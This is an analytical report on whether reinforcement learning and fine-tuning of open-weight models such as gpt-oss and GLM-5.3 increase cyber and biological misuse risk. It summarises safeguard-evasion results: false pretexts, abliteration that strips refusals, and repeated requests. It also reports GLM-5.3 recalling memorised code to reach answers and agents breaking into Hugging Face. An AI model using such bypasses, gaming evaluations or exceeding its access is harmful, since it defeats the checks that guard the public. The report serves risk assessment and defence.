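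RL is less likely to improve a skill the model almost never shows, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, about 27% of groups of 32 answers will include at least one success. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, only about 0.3% will, and the run will use nearly all its computing on failures.

Other researchers think the early experiments were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether RL can teach a model new skills. They invented a set of text-manipulating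 functions that could not have appeared in the pretraining data, and taught the model each one separately. After RL on problems that nested one function inside another, the model could also handle deeper nesting than it had been trained on. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did not have this effect.

These results can be reconciled. RL seems poor at supplying missing knowledge but fairly good at teaching a model to combine steps it already knows, provided the combination succeeds often enough to earn some reward. Whether a new combination of known steps counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Hacking depends heavily on such combinations because an attack usually chains together several individually familiar steps.

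Whether training adds a new ability or only elicits an existing one matters little to an attacker. A model that breaks into a system once in 300 tries is nearly useless against a live network, where the first few failures may raise an alarm. If training raises that rate to one in three, the model becomes much more useful to the attacker, even if a researcher would call the change elicitation. The distinction matters more to a developer who wants to know the worst that others could do with a model. If RL only elicits existing abilities, the developer can estimate the ceiling before release by giving the model a very large number of attempts. But that test will miss some abilities if RL can build new ones, and the developer would have to carry out the training to find them.

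### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI put it through "malicious fine-tuning" (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This training removes a model's refusals and then tries to maximise its skill in a dangerous field, in this case biology or cybersecurity. Earlier open-weight releases usually came with figures on how often the model refused harmful requests, which are of little use for judging a model that anyone can retrain.

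OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with RL experts, good training software, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers acted as the adversary using OpenAI's best RL methods, so they probably had better tools than most real adversaries would.

Researchers first trained an open-weight model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its general ability on tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. They then used RL to train the model on biology questions while it searched the web, and its scores rose substantially on many tests.

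Most of that rise came from compliance and web browsing, and less from a better grasp of biology. The clearest case is a set of free-form questions about biological threats, on which the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals had not held the model back, even after training on data made for that task.

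The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. On four in-house tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

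The cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking-competition challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels, each requiring it to find hidden text by breaking into or decoding something. On professional-level challenges it had not practised, its score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy, where an attack takes many steps in sequence. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

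Removing refusals and adding web search had helped in biology, but not in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, and web searches contributed useful information in only 4% of cases. The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Supervised fine-tuning and various ways of selecting the best of several attempts added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws on their own machines, but a deterrent for anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

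Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, so the company had an interest in the result, though they were unusually open about the study's weaknesses. The training data was fairly small and incomplete, and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. OpenAI had also removed or reduced some biological material in pretraining, so an adversary who trained the model on such material might gain more than RL alone had provided. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error several points wide.

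The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same training. Because only gpt-oss had been trained to the limit of its capabilities, the comparison overstated its danger relative to the others. This made the comparison a cautious basis for deciding whether to release gpt-oss, but it did not show how dangerous the same training could make a stronger open-weight model. The researchers also warned that a series of releases, each seemingly a small step, could together reach a dangerous level of capability.

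### GLM-5.3: the same base, more training

Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both use the same 700-billion-parameter base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai credited all of GLM-5.3's gains to more RL and to synthetic training environments (practice tasks that a program generates). If that is right, comparing the two models is close to a controlled experiment on post-training, because they don't differ in size or pretraining.

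It is less clear how deliberate the cyber gains were. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's announcement described the cyber capabilities as "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of training on ordinary programming. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if training the model to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Either way, the example doesn't show that ordinary coding practice alone would have the same effect.

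The best baseline for GLM-5.2 is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

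GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same test, but testers count successes differently. CAISI gives partial credit for each of 16 signs of progress towards a full attack, while Anthropic counts only complete attacks. The table combines CAISI's July results, Z.ai's published figures (reported by Baptista and Chen for a news agency), and the September results from Anthropic and CAISI that *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares.

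| Test and scoring | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, partial credit | CAISI, July | 21.4% | – | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, partial credit, best of three attempts | CAISI, September | – | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| ExploitBench, developer's own figures | Z.ai, August | – | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks only | Anthropic, September | – | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
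| 100 tasks on other open-source software | Anthropic, September | 0% | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI, September | – | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

Part of the threefold rise in CAISI's ExploitBench scores between July and September may come from a difference in scoring, because the September score takes the best of three attempts and the July report doesn't describe its score that way. A safer comparison comes from a single tester, Japan's AI Safety Institute, which found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

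GLM-5.3 looks strongest on tests of finding flaws. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on one of these, CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It fell well behind Mythos 5 on the harder task of turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours compared with 247. A high score for finding flaws can also exaggerate what an attacker gains. In the original CyberGym research, noze notes, 759 program crashes yielded only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after people checked them.

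### What Anthropic found

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted security organisations because it could build complete cyberattacks without help. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues) reported that anyone could now download a model with comparable abilities.

Vonk reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be luck. On the second test, which required taking full control of other widely used programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

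A handful of successes is weak support for that conclusion. GLM-5.2's score of zero is also weak evidence that it lacked the ability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all of 100 attempts about 90% of the time. GLM-5.2 may already have had a trace of the ability that GLM-5.3 showed, so the test can't show whether Z.ai's training created a skill or made a very rare success more common. The result is stronger evidence of a practical improvement, because it agrees with the Japanese finding and the higher ExploitBench scores.

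In one of several more realistic tasks, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from a known flaw in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single demonstrations by experts who knew what to ask for, so they don't show what a novice could achieve.

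GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests. In a simulated setting, Anthropic tried three ways around these refusals, 50 times each. A false explanation of the task's purpose succeeded 64% of the time. Two methods that require control over how the model runs, or over its weights, succeeded 92% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards in place. Vonk points out that Claude's customers cannot use the two methods that require control over the model.

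The 100% figure is for abliteration, which took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is hundreds of times the $5 that Arditi and colleagues paid to edit a 70-billion-weight model in 2024, but an organised group could still easily afford it.

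For much cyber work, an attacker may not need to remove a model's refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without saying what it is for. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security-testing company, ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, and the model refused none of them. Since gpt-oss had not refused OpenAI's cyber tasks either, lack of skill seems to have limited these models' usefulness to hackers more than refusals did. In cybersecurity, training that adds skill is therefore more worrying than training that only removes refusals.

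GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests. Irregular also examined successful runs in which the model found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of them, the model had recalled the original code, which either gave it an early clue or supported a finding it had already made. Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore come from remembering the code of popular programs. Such memory would help an attacker much less with a company's private software. The three completed network attacks are harder to explain by memory, because the model had to recover from failed approaches and write and repair its own tools.

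Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it benefits if customers and governments regard open weights as dangerous. CAISI, whose assessment was less dramatic, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best US models. Both organisations tested the US models with some or all safeguards switched off, so the scores reflect the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get.

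Other estimates put open-weight models somewhat further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that, on an index the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the previous generation in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

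### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 was a much better starting point than gpt-oss. gpt-oss failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up early, and practice on hacking puzzles did little to correct this. Before Z.ai's extra training, GLM-5.2 could already carry out long programming tasks and earned about a fifth of the available credit on ExploitBench. A model that succeeds this often gives RL plenty to reinforce. On OpenAI's simulated networks, gpt-oss always failed, so training that rewarded only complete success would have had nothing to reinforce.

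OpenAI explained its small cyber gains differently, saying that gpt-oss had already received so much general RL that a little more on hacking could not do much. This probably accounts for part of the result. But GLM-5.2 had also been through post-training and still improved a great deal, so earlier RL evidently leaves some room for improvement.

OpenAI and Z.ai also used different practice tasks. OpenAI's 264 competition challenges covered some skills well, such as code-breaking, and others hardly at all. The solutions were short and artificial, while an attack on a browser may take hours of work on a program with millions of lines of code. Z.ai used software to generate environments, so it could produce many more tasks and vary their difficulty. This helps because a model that fails every hard task can start with easier ones and work upwards.

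The scale of training probably mattered too. Wallace and colleagues describe their training as incremental, an extra stage on top of a nearly finished model, whereas Z.ai credited an expansion of RL for a flagship product.

OpenAI and Z.ai used different models, data and training methods a year apart, and they measured the results on different tests. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Training gpt-oss in Z.ai's environments, or giving GLM-5.2 only OpenAI's 264 challenges, would show how much of the gain depends on the starting model. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to treat OpenAI's result as a finding about gpt-oss in 2025, not as a general limit on what malicious fine-tuning can achieve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level.

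There is less reason to expect the GLM-5.3 result to hold in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a program worked, and repeat the check millions of times, but it can't check whether an organism would grow in a laboratory. OpenAI had to train on written questions with known answers, some of which specialists had to prepare, and a model can become good at those without becoming much more useful for laboratory work. This difference would shrink if automated laboratories or accurate simulations could provide reliable scores.

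### Could a downstream developer do the same?

Much of what Z.ai used is available to others. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and start where Z.ai's extra training started, or download GLM-5.3 and continue from there. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including further training. Z.ai's RL software, slime, is also open source, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. However, Z.ai also reported optimisations that more than doubled the speed of its RL, and a newcomer might not be able to match them.

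The RL for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is a rough guide to the computing cost. It used 2,048 GPUs for nine days, or about 442,000 GPU hours, which comes to about $900,000 at $2 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's abliteration costs. Several million dollars is a safer guess, because newer chips cost more to rent, GLM-5.3 is a large model, and a first attempt would include failed runs. OpenAI assumed a budget of about this size for its hypothetical adversary. A government agency, a large security company or a very successful criminal group could afford this, unlike a student with a Tinker account.

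A suitable set of practice tasks would be harder to get. Hacking competitions and public security tests come with automatic graders, but OpenAI trained on such material and gained little from it. Building thousands of realistic environments takes people who understand both software security and the ways a model can score well without doing the task. AI agents are increasingly able to write and check such tasks, so building them is likely to get easier, and it may already be easier for a team that uses GLM-5.3 itself to do it.

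A downstream developer might also train a model for a narrower purpose than Z.ai did, as Mantic did with forecasting and Bridgewater with financial documents. An attacker who cared about only one kind of industrial controller or banking software might be able to do the same for far less than Z.ai spent. Wallace and colleagues, Fasano and colleagues and CAISI all tested broad ability, so their results are of little use for estimating how much such a specialized model would cost to train.

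Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities may also arise as a by-product of legitimate training for science or security. A company that trains a model to find flaws in its own products would use much the same tasks as an attacker. If it then published the weights, others could use the model for attacks without paying for any of the training. Most misusers have even less reason to train their own hacking model now that Z.ai has released one, GLM-5.3. For them, Z.ai's decision to train and publish that model matters more than their own access to RL.

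## Does wider access to training lead to more misuse?

Cheaper training probably leads to some extra misuse, but most recorded misuse of language models so far has involved no further training. The increase should be largest where a harmful task requires a specialised skill that released models lack and the person misusing the model has the data to teach it.

### The argument from cost

The fullest argument that cheaper training increases harm is still the one Chan and colleagues made in 2023. They define risk as the product of hazard (how severe and widespread the sources of harm are), exposure (how much people come into contact with them) and vulnerability (how badly people suffer when they do). They claim only that cheaper fine-tuning raises the hazard, so a country with good defences could face more attempted attacks and still suffer less from them.

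Their example is a small group, not backed by any state, that wants to carry out a chemical attack. The argument has four premises:

1. Such groups exist and are motivated to attack.
2. What they gain from an attack doesn't depend on the price of fine-tuning.
3. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of an attack, because a fine-tuned model can coach the group through work that would otherwise need an expert.
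4. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't help the people trying to stop them enough to cancel this out.

If the gains stay the same and the costs fall, some groups that used to hold back will go ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups want to carry out a certain attack, and that the value they place on it is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. The attack costs $95,000, counting materials, time, the risk of prison and the training of a model. Only the 50 groups that value the attack at more than $95,000 go ahead.

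| Invented case | Cost of an attack | Groups that attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs $10,000 | $95,000 | 50 |
| Training falls to $1,000 | $86,000 | 140 |
| Training falls to $1,000 and better policing adds $5,000 | $91,000 | 90 |
| Training cost only $370 to begin with and falls to $37 | $94,667 | 53 |

In the second case, attacks become only 9% cheaper but nearly three times as common, because so few groups were attacking before. Total damage would still fall if better defences cut the damage per attack by more than 64%. In the last case, training starts at $370, the estimated price of a small RL run on Tinker. A tenfold price cut makes almost no difference, because training was already a tiny part of the cost. The argument therefore gets weaker as training's share of the total cost of doing harm gets smaller.

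### How well the premises hold

The first premise is obviously true of fraud and hacking. Groups that want to kill large numbers of people are much rarer, but they exist. Chan and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that even a model that fills small gaps in knowledge could matter, because some of the cult's attacks failed due to minor mistakes in method.

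The second premise fits people who attack out of conviction better than people who attack for money. If cheap models let thousands of gangs run the same scam, the public may grow warier and each gang may earn less. But automation could also let a gang target far more victims at once and earn more.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Fine-tuning requires more than computing, and Chan and colleagues thought that a lack of expertise might hold back many groups more than a lack of money. Free software and tutorials had already made the programming easy by 2023, and removing refusals was already very cheap, but Chan and colleagues were much less sure that a group could find the data to add a new skill. Some laboratory knowledge has never been written down, and they cite an argument that the main obstacle to a biological attack is testing, which is far harder than production.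 However, a group that runs a model on its own computer avoids the risk of being reported to the police while looking for a human expert.

They assumed that groups with few resources would use supervised fine-tuning, because RL was complicated and needed expensive data. Hosted services and shared scoring programs have since made RL much easier, so this assumption is out of date.

For the fourth premise, they consider how a state deters an attacker, which requires identifying the attacker and then punishing them. States usually can't identify the attacker because they lack sensors in the right places, and often can't punish the attacker because they are in another country. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't help with either problem, and states could already afford to train models.

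This reasoning works for chemical and biological attacks but much less well for hacking, because defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws and then fix them. Chan and colleagues accept that cheaper fine-tuning could improve automated searches for flaws and so reduce the total damage. Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how much defenders can gain from a capable model, although it was a closed model and Anthropic restricted its release. Fasano and colleagues report that the vetted organisations with access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

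### How long defenders have to prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that access to fine-tuning matters even though pretraining is getting cheaper, because it would take a long time before misusers could build their own models from scratch. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Governments could use those years to develop antiviral drugs or strengthen liability law.

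The calculation leaves out the much quicker route of waiting for another company to pay for the pretraining and publish the weights. For hacking skills, that wait had shrunk to between four and seven months by July 2026, according to AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge to requiring an expert with more than ten years' experience. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

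The upper end comes from tests in which a model attacks simulated networks without help. One network has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders, so the tests show less about attacks on well-protected companies.

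The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It warned against using the result to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. By August, GLM-5.3 had come close to matching that jump on Anthropic's tests.

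AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models and attackers don't yet have similar models without the safeguards. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, already assume that attackers will get such models. In June 2026 they told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

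### More models than anyone can test

Chan and colleagues' second argument is that some dangerous models would go into use untested, even without malicious actors. If many people can share the cost of training, more of them will build models capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities or misalignment. Most will have ordinary reasons, such as wanting a model for their own language or business. Thorough testing takes time, money and experts from many fields, and nobody can easily make scattered, anonymous developers pay for it.

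Testing has become cheaper in at least one field, cybersecurity. Five attempts at each of AISI's 70 tasks use at most 875 million tokens, and ten runs on one simulated network use at most another billion. GLM-5.2 cost roughly $46 per 100 million tokens on the networks, and at that rate all of these tests would cost less than $900. Building the tests was the expensive part, and AISI can reuse them. Most fine-tuned models wouldn't need these tests, because training on an unrelated task, such as answering Estonian tax questions, is unlikely to make a model better at hacking.

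Misalignment is harder to detect with simple tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of good and bad data can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. An outside tester who hasn't seen that data wouldn't know which prompts to try.

The tester also has to know that the model exists, and a downstream developer who trains a model privately doesn't have to tell anyone. Even a bad test result may come too late to help much because, as AISI points out, the developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. So the second argument is now weaker where it relies on the cost of testing, but it still holds for unreported models and for faults that standard tests miss.

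### Marginal risk

Both arguments say that the hazard goes up, but not by how much. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a useful estimate has to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. They set out six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and to whom.
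2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most left out several. For instance, a study might show that a model can write a convincing phishing email but not measure how much better it is than the emails criminals already send.

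In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) ran an experiment that covers more of the steps than most. They tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving the updated version. During that delay, an attacker can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. They considered a hacker of limited means who sets up a web page that steals files from its visitors. Such attacks were already possible, but they took a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted model.

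GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It failed against Google's Chrome, although the team spent around $100,000 trying. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, mostly for preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment, so a hacker starting from nothing would pay far more than $1,000 for the first success.

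Defenders can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

GLM-5.3's release clearly added to the risk in this case, but access to training did not. The team used the model through ordinary commercial providers, and it never refused, because they had described the work as a security exercise. The marginal risk of access to training is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with the same open-weight model as released. Much of the alarming evidence about open-weight models is not evidence about that added risk.

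Assessments of marginal risk can also understate the total risk when releases come one after another. Suppose each new open-weight model makes misusers 10% more likely to succeed than the last. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor might reasonably approve all of them, yet after eight releases misusers would succeed more than twice as often as at the start. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning when they tested gpt-oss. Risk from fine-tuned models can accumulate in the same way, because anyone can start from the best one already published.

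Comparing every release with a fixed point, such as the models of January 2025, would reveal the build-up, but the developer of the eighth model couldn't use that comparison to decide what to do. Holding the model back would prevent only the last 10%, because the first seven would still be available. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge the effect of one company's decision, but a government that wants to limit the total has to look at the whole series.

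### When training makes a difference

Misusers have little reason to train a capable model if they can easily talk it into helping. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but that repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help, and that simple false pretexts worked.

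Training should matter more for tasks that general models do badly. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models for long confidence scams, in which the model befriends victims in convincing everyday language with very little human supervision. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that attackers could fine-tune a model against their specific targets. Of these two predictions, the one about scams is more plausible in the near term, because good data is usually the hardest thing to get for training, and an established fraud gang already has records of which conversations led to a payment.

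Few would-be poisoners or bioterrorists have anything comparable. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss on biology, most of the improvement came from web searches and from the model no longer refusing to answer. That kind of training mainly restores the answers that refusals had withheld, and a misuser would still have to do the laboratory work.

### What misusers have done so far

Criminals were selling modified open-weight models by 2023. That year, the security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, further trained on malware data. Another security company, Cato Networks, reported that by 2025 newer services called WormGPT were running on xAI's closed Grok and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. Their makers had relied largely on rewritten system prompts, possibly with some fine-tuning. As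 general models improved, criminals evidently had less need to train their own.

State hackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that generated its commands by sending requests to the ordinary public version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence.

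The clearest harm from fine-tuning itself involves image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open image models to produce new abuse images of real victims. This closely fits the argument from cost, because the computing was cheap, the offenders already had the data, and commercial services would have blocked them.

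Lack of skill still seems to limit what criminals achieve with language models. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that attackers who used to buy malicious chatbots could now build their own from GLM-5.2. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in the same article that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found was not very good, and that attackers did not yet have the skill to use AI on as large a scale as they wanted.

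GLM-5.3 was a better test of the warnings because it came close to Mythos, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. In early October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence of much change. He wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden collapse. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*, summarises the argument and adds that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. According to Blanco, Lambert also pointed out that public records link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

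Those records are lopsided, though. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their customers do, and they publish reports on the misuse they find. Nobody can see in the same way how a criminal uses a model running on their own computer. As Blanco notes, an attack can also happen without anyone connecting it to a particular model.

The lack of publicly attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against the immediate wave of disasters that some people feared, but poor evidence against a handful of attacks or a slow increase. Suppose each serious attack using GLM-5.3 had a 20% chance of being publicly traced to the model within the month (another invented figure). The chance of hearing about no attacks would be 80% if there had been one, but only 11% if there had been ten.

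Later that month, many reports of critical flaws in widely used software appeared, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for what would be an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, does nothing until someone visits the hacker's web page.

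*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that security testers and other well-meaning hackers carried out most of the important hacks up to 29 October, so those hacks had not caused major damage. Mowshowitz expected that luck to end. The month's events are weak evidence about access to training either way, because nobody can tell from a newly discovered flaw which model found it or whether anyone had fine-tuned that model.

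### Benefits to defenders and researchers

Refusals hinder defenders as well as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models had failed to help it respond, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The letter also reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from its author's own team. A second DeepLearning.AI letter, *When guardrails go wrong*, argues that the Hugging Face case shows how open-weight models make defence easier. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not only the organisations that a few closed-model companies select.

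Like many attackers, these defenders mainly needed a capable model that wouldn't refuse, and they could use it as released. But training could give them a further advantage. A company can fine-tune a model on its private code and records of past break-ins, which attackers usually don't have, without sending that data to an outside provider. Finding flaws faster helps only if the company can also fix them and get the fixes to users, and the Firefox experiment suggests that fixes often reach users too slowly.

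Safety research depends on access to weights more directly. To discover how refusal works, Arditi and colleagues had to measure and alter models' internal activity, which the usual interface to a closed model doesn't allow. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its research on model transparency. In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University examined more than 250 scientific publications that relied on access to weights and identified seven kinds of use, including fine-tuning and the study of models' internal workings.

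Some experiments require training a model as well as inspecting it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that "B is A". Researchers established this by fine-tuning models on facts stated in only one direction. Other researchers had to train models in harmful ways to show how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards and how narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. A training service that rejected every customer with harmful-looking data would reject these researchers too.

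## How does access to training change competition among AI developers?

Private records that help a defender fine-tune a security model can also help a company build a product. A downstream developer that starts from published weights skips pretraining, which few companies can afford. It spends its money on its own data and RL, and sells a model that does one job well. A maker of programming tools and a customer-service company have built models this way that perform nearly as well as the largest laboratories' models in their fields, or slightly better, and cost a fraction as much to run. Both still needed another company's base model, and a few companies control much of the computing and hosting that such work requires.

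### Cursor's coding models

Cursor makes a programming tool in which an AI agent writes and edits code. It began by selling access to other companies' models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which now offer the competing tools Claude Code and Codex. In March 2026 it released Composer 2 as its own model. The launch post called the model "frontier-level" but did not say which model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Within a day a developer found a model name containing "kimi" in the software's settings, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2026), and said the work was part of an authorised commercial partnership run through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

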